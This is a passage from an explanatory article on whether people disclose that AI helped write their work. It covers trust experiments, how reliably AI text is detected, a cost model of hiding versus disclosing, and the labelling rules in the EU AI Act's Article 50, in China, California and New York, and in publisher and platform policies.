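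Almost all of these experiments asked people to judge strangers. Reif told Dolan that the effects might be weaker if evaluators already worked with the person. A manager who has watched someone work hard for ten years has better evidence of her diligence than a note saying she used a chatbot.

### Finding out later

The Pew survey that Kennedy describes came closer to testing how people react when they discover that AI was used in a work. Its 5,023 American participants imagined learning only afterwards that AI had been involved, for example in a painting they really liked, and their reactions leaned negative.

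The painting question is about whether people would like the painting less, not whether they would trust the painter less, and it doesn't involve anyone hiding the AI. It is therefore better evidence of how people feel about AI-made work than of what a person risks by hiding it. People were also predicting their own reactions, and someone who says that AI wouldn't change her view of a painting might feel differently when she learns that AI was used.

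Long and colleagues tested late discovery directly in December 2024. They showed 1,500 Americans four health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency. Some people saw posts labelled as edited or generated by AI, some saw a statement that no AI was used, and some saw no mention of AI. A final group also saw no mention of AI while reading, but afterwards learned that news reports had found that the CDC used AI for posts like these and had decided not to say so.

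Participants then rated the CDC's trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.62 among people who never heard that AI was involved. It was only 0.01 points lower among those who saw an AI label from the start, but 0.51 points lower, or about 9%, among those who found out later.

Long and colleagues also report that disclosure in general lowered trust by 0.18 points. That figure combines the two labelled groups with the late-discovery group. If the three were about the same size, late discovery accounts for nearly all of the drop. Labelling the posts from the start didn't measurably harm the agency.

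Labeling the posts lowered their credibility by 0.18 points from 6.19, and people who saw a label learned less. The researchers put the loss in learning at 17%, which overstates it, because their model shows a 17% fall in the *odds* of answering a question correctly. Someone who would otherwise get 80% of the answers right would get about 77%.

This experiment is the best evidence on exposure, but it was about an agency rather than a person. The late group also learned at the same time that the CDC had used AI and that it had deliberately kept quiet about it. Since the early label hardly reduced trust in the agency, people probably minded the concealment rather than the AI use.

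Schilke and Reimann also concluded that trust in an individual falls further if somebody else reveals the AI use, for example after running a detector, than if the person discloses it herself. Schilke called exposure by a third party "the worst possible outcome" for trust. Ober doesn't give the size of the extra loss, which a person deciding whether to stay silent would most want to know.

### Whether anyone would notice

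In YouGov's August 2025 survey, 8% of Americans thought they could detect AI writing very well and another 32% somewhat well. About 41% thought they were not very good or not at all good at it, and 20% weren't sure. The published questions did not test whether they were right. Few people get much feedback on their guesses, because a reader who suspects that a chatbot wrote a colleague's email rarely finds out, and she can remain confident even if she is wrong half the time.

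The earlier experiments on AI-written messages suggest that even people who are good at spotting AI text may not think of AI while reading an ordinary message. Long and colleagues likewise report that their participants didn't suspect AI when nothing mentioned it. But as far as the researchers knew, the CDC's posts contained no AI material, so the participants were right not to suspect it, and the finding doesn't test detection.

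A suspicious reader may also accuse people who used no AI. In an invented example, a manager receives 100 reports, of which a chatbot wrote 20. She suspects 14 of those 20, but also 16 of the 80 that people wrote themselves. More than half of her suspicions are wrong, even though she catches 70% of the AI reports and clears 80% of the others. Software detectors have the same problem when AI text is rare.

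A false accusation could harm a writer as much as a true one if the manager believes it, even though the falsely accused writer saved no time by using AI. Nearly half of the respondents in one of Use.AI's June surveys worried about false accusations.

Writers can't easily protect themselves by announcing that they used no AI. Carnevale describes a second experiment, about an advertising employee known for her creativity. Saying that she used AI in her creative work harmed her reputation, but saying that she avoided it helped her no more than not mentioning AI. Long and colleagues also found that denying AI use gave the posts no clear advantage over not mentioning it. Neither study tested a denial after an accusation, when drafts and notes might help more than a statement alone.

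People can also discover undisclosed AI use without recognising the style. The writer may leave a chatbot's opening remark in the text, or a colleague may see her screen. Her manager may ask where a figure came from and find that she can't explain it. The risk is probably lowest for a private email that one person reads and deletes. A published article stays available to critics and to better detectors for years, so the chance of exposure keeps growing.

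### When hiding is cheaper

Suppose a person who discloses AI use loses *d* in trust and opportunities. If she hides it, she loses nothing unless someone finds out, which happens with probability *q* and loses her *e*. Her expected loss from hiding is *qe*, which is smaller than *d* whenever *q* is below *d/e*. If she would lose 10 by disclosing and 25 by being exposed, hiding has the smaller expected loss until the chance of exposure reaches 40%.

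| Cost of disclosing (*d*) | Cost of exposure (*e*) | Hiding is cheaper if the chance of exposure is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 83% |
| 10 | 25 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 2 | 25 | 8% |

The harm from exposure, *e*, includes the harm of people knowing about the AI, which disclosure also causes. Only the difference between *e* and the harm from disclosure, *d*, is a punishment for hiding it. If people reacted to exposure no worse than to disclosure, the two harms would be equal, and a person could expect to lose less by hiding unless exposure was certain. Any self-interested case for disclosure therefore depends on the finding that exposure does more harm.

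On the trust ratings in the CDC experiment, *d* was 0.01 and *e* was 0.51, so hiding would lose more trust on average than disclosing once the chance of exposure passed 2%. But the estimate of *d* is imprecise. If the early label lowered trust by 0.17 points, which the data allow, the threshold would be about 33%. An agency that cared more about people believing and remembering its posts than about its reputation could still prefer to hide the AI. No such threshold can be calculated for individuals, because published accounts of the Arizona experiments report which of the two losses was larger but not their ratio.

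People also deal with the same colleagues repeatedly. If a worker hides ten reports and each has a 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). If exposure means a loss of 25, her expected loss from hiding all ten is about 10. She would also lose 10 by disclosing all ten if the first disclosure settled what colleagues think of her, but she would lose 100 if each disclosure did the same damage. Her manager might also start to doubt the other nine reports after catching one, in which case she would lose far more than 25 from exposure.

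Some people also dislike hiding things, whether or not anyone finds out. If the worry and guilt count as a loss of 3, a person loses less by hiding than by disclosing only when 3 + 25*q* is less than 10, so her threshold falls from 40% to 28%. She could avoid both losses by not using AI, which makes sense if the benefit of using it is smaller than either loss.

The formula leaves out other people's losses. If a job applicant hides AI's part in a writing sample and gets a job she can't do, her employer and colleagues bear much of the loss. The formula also leaves out duties. Someone who has promised a client to write a speech herself breaks that promise if a chatbot writes it, even if the client could never find out. A low chance of exposure doesn't justify keeping quiet about AI use, though it may explain why people do it.

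An employer who wants more disclosure could make hidden AI use more likely to be exposed, punish it more heavily, or reduce the penalty for disclosing it. Schilke and Reimann suggest enforcing compulsory disclosure with tools such as AI detectors, and encouraging a culture that treats AI use as legitimate. Enforcement also increases the risk to people who used no AI, because more checks produce more false accusations and heavier penalties make each one more harmful. Reducing the penalty for disclosure doesn't have this drawback, but it would help little if the work was supposed to show what the person could do alone.

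### Why silence is not an admission

A familiar argument in economics implies that people's silence should reveal what they are hiding. If sellers of used cars could cheaply prove that their engines were sound, all those with good cars would do so, and buyers would suspect any seller who offered no proof. By the same reasoning, one might expect readers to suspect that an unlabelled report was made with AI.

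Readers can't tell from silence whether someone is hiding AI use, because people who used no AI usually say nothing about it either. Those people can't easily prove they used none, and the experiments on denial suggest that saying so gains them little.

If 40 of 100 employees used AI to write a report and 46% of those 40 didn't disclose it, about 18 unlabelled reports would involve AI. The 60 reports written without AI would also be unlabelled. A reader should therefore put the chance that AI was involved in an unlabelled report at 18 in 78, or about 23%, down from 40% before she noticed that it had no label.

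| Employees who used AI | AI users who stay silent | Non-users who declare that they used none | Chance that a silent report involved AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 46% | 0% | 23% |
| 40% | 46% | 54% | 40% |
| 40% | 46% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 46% | 0% | 81% |

Silence raises suspicion only if people who used AI are more likely to stay silent than people who didn't. In the example, that would require more than 54% of non-users to declare that they had worked without AI. Such declarations still seem much rarer than that, even among mathematicians. Only six of the 152 preprints De Bie read included a statement that no AI had been used.

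The last row shows another way that staying silent can stop protecting a writer. If 90% of employees use AI, a reader can assume that an unlabelled report probably involved it, though she would have assumed this about any report. Long and colleagues cite a study by Jakesch and colleagues in which people lost trust in texts they thought AI might have written, particularly when human and AI texts openly appeared side by side. If readers come to expect AI everywhere, they may trust all unlabelled writing a little less. People who write without AI would then be trusted less because others didn't disclose their use of it.

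## What law, publishers and platforms require

People who hide a chatbot's part in their work break no labelling law in most everyday cases, though they may lose their colleagues' trust if found out. Even in the European Union, where new rules on AI content took effect three days after the survey's release, they can sign a memo, private email or homework assignment written by a chatbot without labelling it. The law mostly places duties on AI companies and organisations that publish. Journals and bookselling platforms often require more of individual writers than the law does.

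### What Article 50 covers

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets different disclosure duties for providers and deployers. Providers are the companies that put AI systems on the market under their own names, and deployers are the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally.

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark the audio, images, video and text their systems generate, in a form that software can detect. They don't have to mark the results of standard editing or changes that leave the user's material substantially the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules, counts correcting grammar as standard editing,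 but not summarising a text or rewriting it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning.

If Use.AI sells in the EU, it is probably a provider itself because it offers chatbots under its own name, even though other companies built the models.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, describes how to mark text. A PDF or Word file can carry a signed record of its origin and a hidden watermark. Plain text copied from a chat window can carry only the watermark, which is usually a pattern in the choice of words.

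In one common watermarking method, the AI system divides its vocabulary into two halves, changes the division from word to word, and slightly favours one half each time. A human writer would pick from the favoured half about 50% of the time, while the AI might pick from it 60% of the time. A human-written text would reach 60% by chance about 0.3% of the time if it had 200 words, and about 10% of the time if it had 50. Short texts are therefore hard to mark reliably, and the Code requires no watermark below 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

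A manager who suspects that a chatbot wrote a report may not be able to check it for the watermark. According to Orrick, the Code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, until the technology becomes more reliable.

Deployers must tell people that AI was used, in a way they can notice without special software. This duty covers deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video that could pass for authentic, and text published to inform the public "on matters of public interest". The Next Web described the new rules as targeting deepfakes and synthetic media rather than workplace documents. That description is correct for memos but omits the duty to disclose AI use in published text of this kind.

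The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these terms, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle their meaning. Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it. Internal company documents and private correspondence don't count, even if they are written for work. Matters of public interest include politics, public health, the environment and consumer safety, but the Commission excludes fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions.

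People who use AI in a purely personal capacity aren't deployers. The Commission's examples include students who have AI write their homework and individuals who post deepfakes on social media. But someone who regularly earns money from the activity is acting professionally, so a freelance writer can have duties that a hobbyist doesn't.

If an employee uses AI under her employer's instructions and control, the employer is the deployer and has to add any required label. It is less clear who the deployer is if she uses a chatbot secretly, because the Commission ties that role to responsibility for the decision to use AI. For example, her employer could publish a health leaflet without a label because she never said a chatbot wrote it.

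### The exception for reviewed text

Text on matters of public interest needs no label if it has been through human review or editorial control and somebody also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This rule is close to the view of the 71% of Use.AI's respondents who thought taking responsibility for accuracy was enough to claim authorship.

The law is stricter than those respondents in one respect, because it requires checking for mistakes as well as accepting the blame for them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance of the text, including its facts. A person or organisation must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find their identity and contact details easily.

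Use.AI's other grounds for ownership are weaker grounds for leaving off the label. In the survey, 69% accepted giving instructions and approving the result, but the Commission rules out "cursory editorial approval" by someone who hasn't engaged with the content. Revision was accepted by 74%, but a person can revise a text without reviewing it. Someone who only corrects the grammar must keep the label, while an expert who checks every claim can leave it off even if they change nothing.

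Suppose the physiotherapist in the earlier example worked in Portugal and posted an article about back pain, written entirely by a chatbot, on her clinic's website. The article would probably count as informing the public about health, so it would need a label unless she checked its advice against what she knew and took responsibility for it under her own name. If she then asked the chatbot to rework the argument, she would lose this exception, because it doesn't cover substantive AI changes made after the review.

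The exception for reviewed text makes sense if the aim is to protect readers from false information. But the Code describes its purpose as informing people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. The exception fits that purpose less well, because reviewing an article doesn't change the fact that a chatbot wrote it.

It may also be hard to prove that nobody reviewed a text. The Code asks most signatories to name the responsible person and describe their review process, but not to record each review. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Many of the unlabelled AI articles in the American newspaper audit might have been legal if European papers had published them after the rules took effect and an editor had checked them properly.

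### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Most of Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment in the Digital Omnibus package gave some providers four more months to mark their systems' output. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the amendment was adopted on 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline.

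| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are talking to an AI system | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output, for systems new to the market since 2 August | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI output, for systems already on the market before then | Providers | 2 December 2026 |
| Disclose deepfakes and unreviewed text on matters of public interest | Deployers | 2 August 2026 |

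The delay didn't affect people and organisations that publish AI text. They don't have to label text they published before 2 August, but text that a chatbot wrote in July and a website published in September needs a label unless the exception applies.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a small publisher with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the rules can complain to them.

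The Code gives companies a ready-made way to comply. Deployers who sign it agree to put a label containing the letters "AI" in a clear place, such as near a text's headline. The Commission offers free icons, including one reading "AI generated" and another reading "AI modified". In user tests, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer than those without one. The "AI modified" icon could apply whether AI wrote one paragraph of an article or most of it, though the Code encourages publishers to explain what AI changed.

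About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft signed the section for providers. Use.AI doesn't appear on the Commission's list under that name. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50, but they have to show authorities that their own methods are adequate.

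### China and two American states

China requires people who publish AI-generated content on an online platform to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool. This duty comes from the central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which have been in force since 1 September 2025 and cover text as well as images, audio and video. The measures have no exception for text that a human has reviewed, and the duty isn't limited to professionals or to matters of public interest.

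Platforms must also check content for AI use. If a file's hidden data show that it is AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If they don't but the user declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If neither applies but the platform detects signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI material. A post written entirely by a person could therefore be publicly labeled as suspected AI material.

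Users can ask an AI service for output without a visible label, but the service must first explain their duty to label it and then keep records for at least six months. The measures set no fines, so regulators handle violations under other laws. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the social platforms Douyin and Xiaohongshu and the AI company DeepSeek were among those that introduced labels, disclaimers or detection tools.

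California regulates the companies that make AI systems instead of the people who use them. Its AI Transparency Act became operative on 2 August 2026 and applies to services with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Companies covered by the act must put hidden marks in their systems' output, offer users a visible label and provide a detection tool. These duties cover only images, video and audio, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, so they don't apply to a chatbot's text.

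New York's law is narrower still. Since 9 June 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose AI-made figures that look like human performers. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* gives the penalties as $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. An advertising agency could therefore have to disclose that the actor in a shampoo advert is AI-made, but this law wouldn't require it to disclose that a chatbot wrote the script.

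### Rules set by publishers and platforms

Private rules can apply to ordinary text that these laws leave alone. They also differ in who learns about the AI.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added AI to its recommendations in 2023. It told journals to ask authors at submission whether they had used AI, and told authors to describe the use in both the cover letter and the paper, so both the editor and the readers should find out. The committee doesn't police authors itself, but a journal can reject a paper, or correct or retract it after publication.

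The Associated Press, a news agency, relied more on limiting AI use than on disclosing it. In its August 2023 guidance, it told its journalists to treat a chatbot's output as unvetted source material and not to use chatbots to create publishable content. A reporter who followed that rule would have no chatbot-written article to disclose. Editors would deal with any violations, and readers might never learn of them.

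In September 2023, Amazon's self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing, began requiring authors to tell it if a book contained AI-generated text, images or translations, even if they had edited the material heavily. They didn't have to disclose AI that had only helped them brainstorm or improve their own writing. Amazon asked for this information when authors set up a book, but didn't show it to customers. It can refuse or remove books that break its guidelines.

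Under the EU's exception, an author who has a chatbot draft a popular book on climate change and then thoroughly checks and rewrites it may not have to label it for European readers. She must still tell Amazon that AI drafted the book, however much she revises it. The 74% of Use.AI's respondents who thought revision made the work theirs might not expect this.

Since March 2024, YouTube has required creators to disclose altered or synthetic material that viewers could mistake for a real person, place or event. They don't have to disclose that AI wrote the script. YouTube labels videos that creators disclose, and it can add a label itself when they don't. If creators repeatedly fail to disclose, it can remove their videos or suspend them from its revenue-sharing programme.

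| Rule | What people must disclose | Who finds out | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical journal editors (2023) | AI used in producing the paper | Editors and readers | Rejection, correction or retraction by the journal |
| Associated Press (2023) | Little, because staff may not publish chatbot text | Mainly editors | The employer |
| Amazon (2023) | AI-generated text, images and translations, even if edited | Amazon only | Refusal or removal of the book |
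| YouTube (2024) | Realistic altered or synthetic scenes, but not scripts | Viewers | Added labels, removal of videos or loss of revenue |

A survey question about "disclosing" AI use doesn't distinguish between these audiences. An author who declares her AI use to Amazon but doesn't mention it in the book has followed the platform's rule, and could still truthfully tell Use.AI that she wouldn't tell her readers.

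### Four AI-made texts

Suppose a chatbot writes most of a work memo, a personal blog post, a fantasy novel and a medical journal article, and a person puts only her own name on each.

| Text | EU's Article 50 | China's measures | California's act | Private rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work memo | No label, because it is internal | Probably no duty unless she posts it on a platform | Doesn't cover text | Her employer's policy, if it has one |
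| Personal blog post | No label, because the use is personal | She must declare it if she posts it on a platform | Doesn't cover text | The blogging service's terms |
| Self-published fantasy novel | No label, because it doesn't inform the public | She must declare it if she publishes it on a platform | Doesn't cover text | She must tell Amazon, but not readers |
| Journal article | Usually no label, because of peer review and the journal's responsibility | May require a declaration if she posts it on a platform | Doesn't cover text | She must tell the journal and readers |

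The memo is probably closest to what most survey respondents picture, and it is the least regulated. Many employers have no policy on generative AI, but other duties, such as a promise to a client, can still apply.

If the blogger regularly earned money from her posts and wrote about elections, she would need to label any post that nobody had properly checked. The novelist could need a label too if she wrote about climate science instead of dragons. The Commission lists an unreviewed, self-published book on climate change as an example of work that doesn't qualify for the exception.

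Not disclosing AI use most clearly breaks a rule in journal articles, and the rule is the journal's own. The Commission treats academic peer review as a form of human review, so the publisher of a peer-reviewed article can leave off the legal label. But authors should already have declared their AI use as part of that process, and the very low declaration rates in journals suggest that many don't.

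### Whether disclosure should be compulsory

The best argument for a compulsory rule is that some people, like Ana, would disclose their AI use if colleagues like Ben had to do the same. If everyone followed the rule, readers would also know when AI wrote a text.

The argument is strongest for work that readers use to judge the writer, such as exam essays and writing samples. The EU is concerned instead with large-scale deception and manipulation. That helps explain why its law covers an unchecked website about EU policy but not a student's essay. The student's teacher, however, may have a better reason to want to know whether AI was used.

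#### Where to draw the line

Critics object that nobody can say how much AI help requires disclosure. The EU rules don't require providers to mark minor polishing, but they do require a mark on rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning. A user who asks a chatbot to "make this sound more professional" could get either kind of edit. The exemption for standard editing appears only in the paragraph for providers, not in the one on published text. This probably matters little to a careful author, who will have reviewed her own article anyway.

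Although the line between AI-made and human-made work is unclear, an article that a chatbot wrote from a one-line prompt is AI-made on any sensible definition. A rule could avoid a yes-or-no threshold by asking people to describe what AI did, as the medical journal editors do. But this takes more effort, and people who keep no records of their AI use may not describe it accurately.

#### Punishing the honest

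A rule that only some people follow could make things worse for those who do. In the earlier example of 100 employees, 40 of whom used AI, an unlabelled report had a 23% chance of involving AI. Suppose a new rule cuts the share of AI users who stay silent from 46% to 25%. Ten of the 70 unlabelled reports would then involve AI, so the chance would fall to 14%. Readers would have more reason to trust unlabelled work, and the ten people still breaking the rule would benefit from that trust. Schilke and Reimann found that compulsory disclosure also lowers trust, so people who comply can't count on much credit for their honesty.

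However, a rule also makes being caught worse, because the person has broken a rule as well as kept a secret. In the earlier example, where hiding was the better choice until the chance of exposure reached 40%, a rule that made exposure twice as damaging would lower that threshold to 20%. Whether that is enough depends on how likely people think they are to be caught.

Amazon protects honest authors in another way, by not showing their answers to customers who might judge them. This gives the company useful information but doesn't help readers who want to know who wrote a book. A school or employer could similarly have one person collect the declarations and another judge the work, but this would make no sense if the amount of AI help should affect the mark.

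#### Whether rules change behaviour

The evidence that rules alone increase disclosure is weak. Journals' AI policies made little visible difference in He and Bu's study, and most authors who used AI reportedly didn't comply with the American Association for Cancer Research's requirement to disclose it.

All the disclosures in the newspaper audit came from papers whose policies required them, but the policies may not have caused the disclosures. Newspapers that planned to publish automated weather forecasts may have written a policy and a standard notice at the same time. If so, no reporter disclosed something because of the policy that she would otherwise have hidden.

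It is too early to judge the EU's rules. Providers of older systems only had to start marking their output on 2 December 2026, and the rules for publishers are four months old. Counting labels would also be misleading, because a publisher can comply by reviewing its AI text instead of labelling it. Researchers would need to know how many unlabelled AI articles a competent person had checked.

Asking people directly whether they used AI seems more promising than relying on them to read a policy. In the postcard experiments, people credited the AI far more often when they chose from a list that included it than when they filled in an empty box, though that wasn't the only change. Yet many of the journal authors in Oxford University Press's survey said the journal hadn't asked them about AI. Journals could add the question to a random half of their submission forms and compare how many authors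 in each group declare AI use, which would show how much nondisclosure comes from not being asked.
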